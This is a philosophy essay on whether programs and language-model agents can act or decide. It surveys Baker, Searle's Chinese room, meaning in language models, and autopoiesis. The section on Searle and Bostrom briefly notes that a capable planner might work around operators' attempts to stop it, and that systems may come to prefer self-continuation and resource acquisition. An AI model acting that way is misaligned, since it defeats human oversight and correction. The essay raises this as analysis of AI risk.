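# Whether turning inputs into outputs can amount to agency

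## The argument and the terms it uses

In the broadest philosophical sense, an agent is something that does things, rather than just having things happen to it. Computer scientists routinely call their programs agents. A common objection is that a program only turns inputs into outputs, and that anything that does only this decides nothing. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, divides writers on the subject into sceptics and believers. Sceptics treat "the AI is driving the car" as a figure of speech, like "the detergent cleaned the stain". Believers mostly take the agency of their systems for granted. The disagreement matters somewhat in practice, since AI systems already pilot vehicles and make financial trades, as Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI*.

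The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Every step a computer takes follows from physical law and from its program.
2. Its outputs come from matching inputs to patterns.
3. No single self inside the computer unites these steps.
4. Nothing that follows from its outputs matters to it.
5. Therefore a computer does not act or decide.

As written, the conclusion does not follow. The argument needs another premise, that anything of which 1 to 4 are true does not act. People who make the argument rarely say whether all four are needed or one would be enough. A critic has to refute every premise if one is enough, but only one premise if all four are needed.

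Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions takes a first-person perspective, and that computers have none. *Baker's Argument*, a step-by-step commentary, objects that the last claim is too weak to support her title. She needs to show that computers necessarily lack this perspective; otherwise she has shown only that no computer built so far can act. Premises 2, 3 and 4 above have the same weakness, since they may be true of today's computers but false of later ones. Only premise 1 seems true of any possible computer.

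The main views on agency part over these premises:

- Baker accepts premise 3, in the form that a computer has no first-person perspective, and thinks it settles the matter.
- Those who tie agency to life accept premise 4 of ordinary computers, because on their view only a system that has to keep itself going has goals of its own.
- Those who define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects deny premise 2 of some computers, and think that agency does not depend on 3 or 4.
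- Those who define an agent as a whole that holds together agree that unity matters, but deny that premise 3 is true of every computer.
- Compatibilists, who hold that choice can exist in a world governed by laws, accept premise 1 and deny that it counts against agency.
- Daniel Dennett can grant premise 1 and still deny the conclusion, since for him a system is an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is what makes sense of its behaviour.

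### Programs, policies and language models

A program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. A policy is the rule that gives an output for every input or history of inputs, however the machine realises it. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig make the same distinction between an "agent function", an abstract mapping, and an "agent program", which runs on a physical machine. Their example is the square root. Before the 1970s, engineers looked up square roots in large printed tables. Electronic calculators later replaced the tables with a five-line program that gets the same answers in a different way. Premise 2 is a claim about how a machine gets its outputs, so it can be true of one machine and false of another with the same policy.

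In many current systems, nobody writes the rule down. Engineers build a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, and train it by running it on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. Chai and Railton stress that this learning is generic, and that large amounts of data replace pre-programmed rules. "Its program" in premise 1 therefore has to include the trained numbers, which no person chose individually.

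A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train it further to make it useful in conversation, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Given some text, the model produces a probability for each possible next token; the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software often picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The policy of such a system therefore gives probabilities for possible outputs, where a simpler policy would give a single output.

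On its own, a language model produces text and stops. A language-model agent is the same model run in a loop with memory and tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model receives next. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) likewise describe an agent in practice as a model with tools for acting on its environment and observing it.

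All of this is arithmetic, so a sceptic may object that the system is just multiplying matrices. A forum post titled *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* replies that at the level of physics there are only moving particles, and the same physical state of a chip could stand for a number, a letter or a date. Anyone who describes the chip as multiplying matrices has therefore already moved to a higher level of description, and needs a reason for stopping at that one. This reply doesn't show that "deciding" is also a correct description, but it does show that the sceptic can't rule it out merely by pointing out that the chip multiplies matrices.

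### What people call pattern matching

Premise 2 can be read as more than one claim, because people apply the phrase "pattern matching" to at least three different mechanisms. In all of them, the machine supposedly picks an output because the input resembles some stored or learned case, without working out what the output will cause.

A lookup table is the simplest way to turn inputs into outputs. It lists every possible input, or history of inputs, next to an output. Russell and Norvig use the example of a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The machine senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so at each step it receives one of four inputs. After ten steps there are 4 to the power of 10 possible histories, more than a million, and a full table needs a line for each. A table for chess would need far more entries than there are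 atoms in the observable universe. Outside toy problems the lookup table is a thought experiment, but philosophers have found it useful to imagine one that could hold a conversation.

Condition-action rules are much more compact. The vacuum cleaner needs only three: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if on A, go right; otherwise go left. A self-driving taxi might have a rule to brake when the car in front is braking, and that one line covers an enormous number of camera images. But the rule doesn't include the reason for braking. Russell and Norvig contrast it with a goal-based agent, which could reason that a car showing brake lights will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. If it starts to rain, the agent can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the affected behaviour changes with it. They call this "fundamentally different" from following rules,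 because it involves considering the future.

People and other animals also follow such rules. People blink when something nears the eye. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times. If premise 2 alone ruled out agency, a fair amount of what animals do would not count as agency.

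The last mechanism is a trained network that generalises, giving sensible outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual intuition, "similar inputs should yield similar outputs". Premise 2 is much less clearly true here. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects evidence for it: models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and small formatting changes that preserve meaning can change their accuracy a lot. Some of that evidence is old (the networks Lake and Baroni tested were tiny by current standards), and such failures show that a system sometimes matches patterns, not that it does nothing else. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* reports that training on next-token prediction can also produce step-by-step reasoning if the training data has a suitable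 structure, and that models fall back on pattern recognition where the next step is ambiguous.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both rely on pattern matching for everyday causal reasoning because it suits the problems they usually face. If that is right, a sceptic whose case rests on premise 2 has to explain why pattern matching doesn't also rule out agency in people.

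So the premise is true by construction for a lookup table or a set of condition-action rules, but for a trained network it is an empirical claim, which can't be settled just by knowing that the system is a network.

### What "agent" means

Russell and Norvig call anything an agent if it can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and changing them through actuators, such as a robot's motors. They note that a pocket calculator qualifies, since it displays 4 when given 2 + 2, but that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They say the notion is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, complained that if taking input counts as sensing and giving output counts as acting, then every program is an agent.

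In a more demanding sense, an agent is a system that pursues ends. Franklin and Graesser's own definition partly captures this. Their agent acts on its environment over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it will sense later. This is less demanding than it seems, because the agent's "own agenda" can include goals that a designer put in. They accept that a thermostat qualifies, but a payroll program does not, since it runs once and its output does not normally come back to it as input. By the same test, a language model that answers one question and stops is close to the payroll program, while the same model working on a task in a loop with tools has a good claim to count as an agent.

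Miehling and colleagues set a stricter threshold. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat doesn't qualify because its response to temperature is fixed. They say explicitly that this autonomy concerns means, and they treat the origin of the goal as a separate matter. Chai and Railton prefer not to set a threshold. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, from representing its surroundings, through forming expectations and making plans, to working without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero, and a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room scores somewhat higher.

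Another sense of "agent" covers only persons, meaning beings who act for reasons, can say what their reasons were, and can fairly be blamed for what they do. Much of the philosophy of action starts from this sense. Wong cites Elizabeth Anscombe's criterion for intentional action, which requires that whoever acted be able to say, from their own point of view, why they did it. Infants and bats can't do this, which is one reason many philosophers no longer treat the criterion as a test of agency in general.

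People get confused in this dispute when they switch between these senses. Suppose a company's software agent deletes a customer's records. The engineer reports that the agent deleted them, which is true in the textbook sense but conveys very little. The customer takes this to mean that something in the machine was trying to get rid of the records. The company's lawyer answers that a program cannot be held responsible, so the "agent" did nothing and there is no point in asking what its goal was. The lawyer's mistake is the more harmful one, because preventing the next deletion requires knowing whether the software was steering towards some end, perhaps freeing disk space, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone can blame it.

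The argument concludes that a computer does not act or decide, and whether that is true depends on what "agent" means. In the textbook's sense, the conclusion is false of every computer that takes inputs and gives outputs, and the four premises are irrelevant. If "agent" means a responsible person, the conclusion is plausible for present machines, mainly because of premises 3 and 4, but it leaves open whether those machines pursue ends. The real disagreement is about what pursuing ends requires and whether a computer can do it.

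### Two programs that play noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is a small enough game for premise 2 to be applied in practice. There are 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, but most of them cannot occur in a game. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, enumerated the ones that can and found 5,478, including the empty board and finished games.

One program could play from a table with an entry for each of these positions, left blank if the game is over. On its turn, it would look up the current board and play the move written there.

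The other program has no table. On its turn, it tries each legal move in memory, then each reply, and so on until every line of play reaches the end of a game. It scores a win for itself as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and then works backwards. On the opponent's turns it takes the lowest score, assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program, and on its own turns it takes the highest. This procedure is called minimax. If the program does not check for positions it has already searched, a search from the empty board visits 549,946 nodes, of which 255,168 are finished games.

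Both programs play perfectly, meaning they never lose, but they could still choose different moves because a position often offers several equally good ones. Lomont also built a table of only 96 entries that never loses. Moving second against an opponent who played at random, it won about 85% of 100,000 games, while a player using the full set of positions won about 78%. To make our two programs always choose the same move, we need a tie-break, such as taking the lowest-numbered square among the best moves. We can then fill the table by running the search once for every position and recording the results. The programs now share one policy, so no opponent could tell them apart by their moves.

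Both programs are agents in the textbook sense, with the same agent function, and neither is one in the sense reserved for persons. If we ask about ends, the searching program has the better case. It compares what would follow from each move and picks the move with the best result, which fits Chai and Railton's description of decision-making as selecting behaviour by its expected value. The table does no comparing, because all the looking ahead took place earlier, in the search that filled it. Wong argues that we would withdraw an ascription of agency, however good the behaviour, if we found that nothing inside the system could support it. Since we know what is inside the table, this counts against defending it on the ground that it behaves the same way and that "it will block my row" predicts both programs equally well.

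The example is a problem for the sceptic because premises 1, 3 and 4 are equally true of both programs, and premise 2 is true only of the table. Anyone who feels that the searching program comes closer to choosing is relying on premise 2, and must admit that it is false of some computers. Someone who insists that neither program chooses cannot be relying on premise 2, since the search does not match patterns. A sceptic may answer that the search is only a series of small fixed steps, such as placing a mark or comparing two numbers. This is true, but it repeats premise 1.

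The searching program would also change its moves if given a new rule that three in a row loses, while the table would not. Even so, the case that the searching program has a goal of its own is weak. It plays to win because a programmer assigned +1 to winning. If the signs were swapped, it would look just as far ahead in order to lose, and nothing else in the program makes winning the better result.

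## The view that a machine contains no one who acts

The searching program compares moves, yet many people feel that there is nobody in it who wants to win. Several philosophers have argued for this view, though they disagree about what is missing. Lynne Rudder Baker says it is a point of view from which to think "I", John Searle says it is consciousness, and John Haugeland says it is caring how things turn out. If any of them is right, searching further ahead would not make a program an agent.

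### Baker's argument

Baker argued in 1981 that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that this requires an irreducible first-person perspective, which machines lack. She takes the first claim as true by definition. On intentions she follows the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". Nobody has to put the thought into words, but it contains "I", so only something that can think of itself as "I" can have it. A woman who believes that the tallest woman in Vermont will go home has only made a prediction, even if she is the tallest woman in Vermont.

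"Irreducible" means that no name or description can replace "I". Baker shows this with a story. Kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York multi-millionaire, on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He remembers nothing, finds work on a sheep farm, and reads about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper. Since he can believe that he himself is wealthy without believing that J. Johnson is, and the reverse, these are different beliefs about the same man, and only the first would lead him to buy a better farm.

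Baker adds that a self-conscious speaker cannot be wrong about whom "I" refers to. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a mild heart attack instead, but it would make no sense to tell her that the pain is really Ralph's. Baker argues that a computer can be wrong about what its "I" refers to. She imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart in its third-person answers, but in its first-person answers it systematically responds as if it were R. So "I" works for Q like a name, which can be attached to the wrong thing.

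Baker thinks a programmer could not give a machine a first-person perspective, because the program would need rules that turn third-person facts into first-person thoughts, and no such rules exist even for people. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. A person can know a great deal about someone without realizing that he is that person. People come to this realization in such varied circumstances that Baker considers it futile to look for a rule. They also rely on first-person beliefs they already have. Oedipus could never have found out who he was without some belief like "I killed a man".

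She does not expect better hardware to help either. In her view, third-person language will always suffice to describe a computer's states, as it does for a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which defrosting itself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that is in fact itself. She concludes that computers cannot lie, make promises, try to avoid mistakes or be malevolent. She also denies full agency to dogs and chimpanzees in the 1981 paper, which some readers will count against it.

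The argument is good on the difference between "I" and a name, but much weaker on machines. The story of Q shows that someone could build a computer that misuses "I", but not that every computer must misuse it. A warehouse robot that has lost the record of its own number might receive a notice that unit 7 has a low battery, file the notice and carry on working, although it is unit 7. When its own gauge later drops, it drives to the charger. To explain this, we have to distinguish information about a unit that is in fact the robot from information that the robot uses as its own, which looks a lot like J. Johnson's situation. Baker can't easily reply that the robot has no thoughts, because she agrees, for the sake of argument, to count any internal state with the right sort of content as a thought.

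### Berkich's reply

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, argues that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She pictures a machine as something like an old wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic disks. Each disk made the car follow a particular route, and the car could do only what someone had already cut into a disk. But a machine with sensors gets information that no programmer supplied, as if the toy had an echo-locator and a disk that notched itself when the car met an obstacle. Other machines learn by trial and error. Some programs are produced by repeated mutation and selection, and some write other programs.

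This is a fair criticism of the picture, but on its own it doesn't refute Baker. Her claim was that no rule leads to the first-person perspective, and a rule that a machine learned for itself is still a rule. Berkich's web commentary, *Baker's Argument*, comes closer to the real issue by asking whether the perspective is computable, meaning whether a series of small, precise steps could produce it, no matter who or what wrote the steps. It answers that nobody has any idea, and it allows Baker a presumption that the perspective is not computable, because the question seems to be part of the unsolved problem of machine consciousness.

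Even that presumption may be too generous. Baker argues against rules on the ground that nobody can deduce "that's me" from facts about some person. But small children come to think of themselves as "I", so they must get there by some process other than deduction. The absence of a valid inference therefore doesn't show that there is no mechanism. Perhaps a brain can run the mechanism and a computer can't, but Baker would need a separate argument for that.

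Berkich also attacks the claim that intentions need an irreducible first-person perspective. He prefers Donald Davidson's account of intention, in which a person does A with the intention of doing B if they favour doing B, believe that doing A will achieve it, and this attitude and belief cause them to do A in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude luck. Suppose Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. Without his noticing, a hijacker diverts it to England. He boarded because of his desire and got what he wanted, but only by accident.

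Nothing in this account requires the agent to think "I shall". Berkich adds that a caveman who first had to think "I shall climb this tree" would lose precious seconds in escaping a sabre-toothed tiger. This objection is weak because Castañeda's intention is a disposition, and having a disposition takes no time. Baker's later work provides a better objection. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and dogs share. A dog that wants its bone remembers where the bone is and digs there. It is automatically at the centre of its own world and needs no concept of itself.

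If a dog can act on a rudimentary perspective, it is hard to see why a machine could not. Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover built a map, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and picked one. The map, like the dog's memory of the yard, was useful only because it related things to the rover's own position. Berkich calls this intention-forming of the crudest sort, but he admits that someone still has to show that a computation can amount to a belief or a desire, which Searle says nobody can do.

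### The Chinese room

Searle (1932–2025) published his thought experiment in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* surveys the very large literature that followed. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't recognize as questions. By following the rules, he passes out answers so good that the people outside believe they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. In his view, brains think because of their particular biological powers, which a program leaves out.

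People mostly discuss the Chinese room as an argument about meaning, but it applies equally well to motive. In Searle's 1990 Scientific American version, one of the questions is "What's your favorite color?" A convincing answer would name a colour. The man may well have a favourite, but it has no influence on what he hands back, because he is only trying to follow the book. The encyclopedia describes a forerunner of the room that makes this plainer, a chess program on paper that Alan Turing wrote about in 1948. A person could carry out the program by hand and pass out strings such as "N-KB3" without knowing that chess exists. The moves might be good, but this person would not be trying to win, and nobody else is in the room.

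The most common answer, which Dennett and many others give, is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle responded that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. He would then be the entire system and could converse in Chinese outdoors, but he still would not know what the Chinese words meant.

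Ned Block and David Cole both think this would be more like a case of multiple personality, with two minds in one head. Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's, and his memories and wishes will play no part in producing them. Haugeland similarly objects that the man merely implements the program, so his failure to understand is as irrelevant to whether the mind he implements understands as a single neuron's failure to understand English is to whether a person does.

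These critics have shown that the man's ignorance proves nothing about the whole, but not that the whole understands anything. Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would arise alongside the man without his noticing. The encyclopedia extends the case to agency by supposing that the symbols control a giant robot, which smashes much of Tokyo while the man follows his instructions. The man isn't guilty, because he isn't the one doing it. Searle could accept this and say that nobody is doing it. But that answer wouldn't help someone trying to stop the robot, because it doesn't help predict where the robot will go next.

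Others reply that a computer shut in a room could never understand, but that one with a body might. With cameras, wheels and arms, it could learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answered that a camera would only send the man more symbols. He imagined a ticker tape printing digits that the man must also look up, without knowing they come from a camera. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man with a rule book is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, not that every link would fail.

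Fodor seems to be right about this, but the robot reply is less help in explaining motive than meaning, because a camera might make a symbol refer to hamburgers but won't make the robot hungry.

Searle also conceded that if a robot behaved exactly like a person, it would be reasonable to credit it with understanding until we learned that it was only shuffling symbols. But we could learn the equivalent about people. Ray Kurzweil remarks that a brain works through changing concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves. Searle would say that the brain's chemistry has the powers needed for understanding and that a computer's circuits lack them, but nobody can tell from a system's behaviour whether it has those powers.

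### Whether language models mean anything

Searle's argument was about all programs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue specifically about language models, without relying on claims about consciousness or a first-person perspective. They claim that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

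They support the first claim with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently. They then argue that the meaning of every word depends on the speaker's intention in this way to some degree. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and many different conventions could govern them, so a speaker has to settle on one set. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

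They require only that Sita have a concept of the animal, distinct from her concept of the sports equipment, and that this concept explain why she said the word. They call this an implicit intention. It doesn't require her to think about conventions or be able to say what she intends, and it is far less than Baker demanded.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that language models lack even this much rests on how the models work. Software chooses the tokens for efficiency, so a token may be a fragment with no meaning. The model handles only strings of numbers that stand for tokens. The same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and they argue that it cannot determine from the numbers which kind of data it has. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls that the F train stops near the campus and says so because she believes it.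 Asked the same question, the model calculates which token is likely to come next. We find its answers meaningful because we treat them as if a competent speaker had written them, much as we might read a sentence in the trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn true things by relying on it.

One objection is that people often use words without knowing much about what they refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is a false one from an unreliable website. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Language models also got their words from such a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as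 others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

The argument's weak point is its account of the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same string of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the input numbers, but the network then repeatedly adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens around it. After a few such steps, "bat" has different representations in a text about caves and a text about cricket, and these influence the words that come next. That is at least the beginning of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask of Sita, and whether it is enough depends on what researchers find inside particular models.

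They also assume a model trained only on text, but many current models learn from images as well. They could use Searle's answer to the robot reply, since software turns images into numbers too. Fodor's objection to Searle would then also apply to them.

They also ask us to imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its text had exactly the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. The argument does not establish this. People write "bat" near "cave" because of what the word means and where bats live, so meaning could affect a model through the statistics. By the same reasoning, we could imagine the temperature changing while the mercury in a thermometer stayed still, and conclude that the thermometer is not sensitive to temperature.

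Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is true, it would mean that a language model asserts nothing, and so can't lie in the ordinary sense. The model could still pursue ends. They say that if language models have implicit intentions, these are intentions to predict a missing token. And when a language-model agent issues a command to delete a file, the file is deleted whether or not the command meant anything.

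### Whether danger needs a real motive

Searle applied his view to the risks of AI in October 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for *The New York Review of Books*. Bostrom had warned that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy them. Searle replied that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the prospect of their rising up to kill us "is not a real danger". A conscious person could program robots to kill people, but on Searle's view machines have no beliefs or desires that could lead them to set out to do it themselves. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the review at length. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares the danger that remains on this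 view to that of fires and nuclear reactors, which people can misuse.

Searle used the same grounds to deny that Deep Blue, the IBM computer, played chess against Garry Kasparov in the sense that Kasparov played Anatoly Karpov. Searle argued that Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that a knight threatened his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing.

Searle considered the objection that behaviour might be all that matters. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his answer that behaviour is enough for flying planes or winning at chess, and nobody need care whether the computer is conscious. But if the worry is about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, Searle said, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness.

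The answer works only if the worry is about malice, and Bostrom's was not. He says in a footnote to his book that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, but considers the question irrelevant to his concerns. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, likewise wrote that the concern is simply a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the expected results score on an objective that people supplied. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the best-scoring plan will often push that thing to an extreme. For example, if someone asks for the cheapest way to heat a house and doesn't mention air quality, the best-scoring plan may well involve burning tyres, without any malice towards the neighbours.

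MIRI adds the real example of Knight Capital, a firm whose faulty trading software made millions of trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million, without any malice. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls would care more about which outcomes Deep Blue promotes, and how well it promotes them, than about whether it technically counts as a chess player.

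Searle's own thought experiment makes his position harder to defend. The Chinese room argument works only if a system that understands nothing can give the same answers as one that understands. If a system can behave as though it understands without understanding, then a machine without motives can presumably do everything a malicious one would do, so Searle can't rule out that behaviour by arguing that the machine has no motives.

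He might answer that this reduces the danger to an ordinary accident with a tool, which he never denied. In a sense it does. But a good enough planner, unlike a reactor, might find a way round whatever its operators did to stop it, because plans that allow for interference score better. Precautions that suit a reactor may therefore be no use against a planner, even if neither wants anything.

The reply to Searle leaves his use of the words "belief", "desire" and "agency" unchallenged, and treats talk of a machine's goals as shorthand for the outcomes it tends to bring about. It also gives no reason to expect any actual machine to be dangerous. Russell claims that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, as means to its task. This claim about behaviour needs its own evidence, which includes incidents with AI agents in 2026.

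It also doesn't settle who is to blame. If the robot in Tokyo had no motives, we can't blame the robot and have to look to the people who built or started it. Moral standing, meaning whether a thing's interests count for their own sake, is a separate question. MIRI gives the example of a bear. People can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious. If they learned that it was, they would keep the same distance as before, but how they ought to treat it would change.

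### Whether computers care

Blame and moral standing both seem to depend on whether anything matters to the machine. Haugeland argued that nothing does, or as he put it, computers don't give a damn. According to Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI*, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that experience can enlarge or diminish them. His examples are guilt, shame and embarrassment. Someone translating an embarrassing story into German has to see that it is embarrassing, and Haugeland thought that only a being with a self to be embarrassed could understand it. This argument is separate from the Chinese room argument, which he rejected.

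As a prediction about translation, Haugeland's claim has not held up well. Current language models can usually explain why a remark in a story was embarrassing, and they translate such stories competently. Haugeland could say that they do so without real understanding, but then we can no longer judge understanding by the quality of a translation. Whether computers care is a separate question, and the answer depends on what caring is.

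A father still cares about his daughter when he is asleep or has spent an hour thinking only about a tax return. This seems to be true because of the place she has in his life. He wakes when she cries, leaves work when the school calls, and gives up a holiday to pay for her dental treatment. Someone who weeps at a film about a famine and never thinks of the famine again cares less than the tears suggest. Harry Frankfurt, too, explained caring mainly by how it guides a person's conduct over time. If caring is instead a feeling, whether a machine cares is part of the question of whether it is conscious, and nobody knows how to find out.

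A lasting role is not enough for caring, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years without caring about the temperature. The father's concern also often outweighs his other aims, changes what he notices, and leads him to make plans he would otherwise have no reason to make. The noughts-and-crosses program has nothing like this, since its +1 for winning affects only its choice of move. A machine with a long memory and many tasks could have something like it if one aim kept reshaping how it pursued all the others.

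Haugeland would presumably say that such a machine still had no shame. An engineer could give it some of the effects of shame, so that after a failure it might rate its own reliability lower, avoid the same mistake and try to make amends. If anything is still missing, it is the feeling of shame. The feeling isn't needed to predict what the machine will do, but it may be the most important part for moral standing, because a machine that feels nothing doesn't suffer when its plans fail.

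It still sounds odd to say that this machine cares. An engineer could reverse its aim overnight, as with the noughts-and-crosses program, and the machine would lose nothing it needed.

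## The view that only self-maintaining beings have goals of their own

Nobody could reverse a bacterium's aims so easily. Many bacteria swim towards sugar, and one that swam away from it would probably starve. Some biologists and philosophers think this distinguishes agents from machines. On their view, a thing has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence, because only then can events be good or bad for the thing itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. They don't require consciousness or a first-person perspective, and they count a single cell as an agent, whereas Baker denied full agency even to dogs.

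### What a cell does to stay alive

In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts, which in turn keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts such systems with machines that make something other than themselves, such as car factories.

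Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell maintains itself. Metabolism turns nutrients into proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the fluid inside the cell to have the right composition. The cell maintains that composition by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane, which is itself made of fats and proteins. Each process needs the others, so if one stops for long, they all fail. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it doesn't make its own wick, whereas a cell uses energy to build the structures that direct that energy.

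*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) holds that in self-maintaining systems goals take the place of equilibria. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom and stays there, and nothing has gone well or badly for it, but a cell that reaches chemical equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas had said much the same in the 1960s, arguing that a metabolism has to keep doing something in order to exist, so existing is its intrinsic goal. Sugar is then good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, even if nobody is watching. A program has no such needs, since its file stays on the disk whether or not the program runs.

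This argument gives little support for the step from what a thing needs to what it aims at. A hurricane needs warm water, but few people would say it aims to find some. Defenders can answer that the bacterium, unlike the hurricane, adjusts its behaviour to get what it needs. This difference is real, but machines can adjust their behaviour too, so defenders still have to explain why adjusting behaviour creates a goal only when it serves survival.

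### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger argues that algorithms differ from organisms in three ways, and that "AI agent" is therefore a misnomer.

The first difference is that an organism manufactures itself. Its main goal is to stay alive, which nobody gave it, whereas an algorithm's target comes from someone else, even if it is as general as completing text. Jaeger accepts that a program may choose among tasks without supervision, but says it does so on behalf of a person or an organisation. A program also uses no energy to keep itself in existence, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs.

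If yeast has goals while it is growing, then being able to stop and restart a thing doesn't show that it has no goals. People freeze-dry yeast, keep it in a cupboard for a year and revive it with warm water.

Jaeger's second contrast is that cells lack the separation between hardware and software found in computers. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, DNA is the nearest thing to software, but it encodes the enzymes that read it, as if a program had to build the computer that runs it. The DNA doesn't encode everything, since how a protein folds depends partly on the fluid around it, which the whole cell regulates. An algorithm, by contrast, affects the world only through its users or through motors and other devices that somebody else provided.

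This contrast describes well how cells and computers differ, but it's hard to see why it should matter to whether something has goals. A deaf woman with a cochlear implant hears her son through a device that a company designed, and when she answers him, the action is still hers. The contrast helps explain why a cell is fragile in a way that a program is not, so perhaps its main use is to support the first argument.

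The third contrast uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", someone has defined every possibility and rule in advance, as in noughts and crosses. In a "large world", information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm could do this in general. To define a problem, the algorithm would need to know which facts are relevant, but finding those facts is another problem that needs defining, and so on without end. He says even a bacterium avoids this regress, because it has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins.

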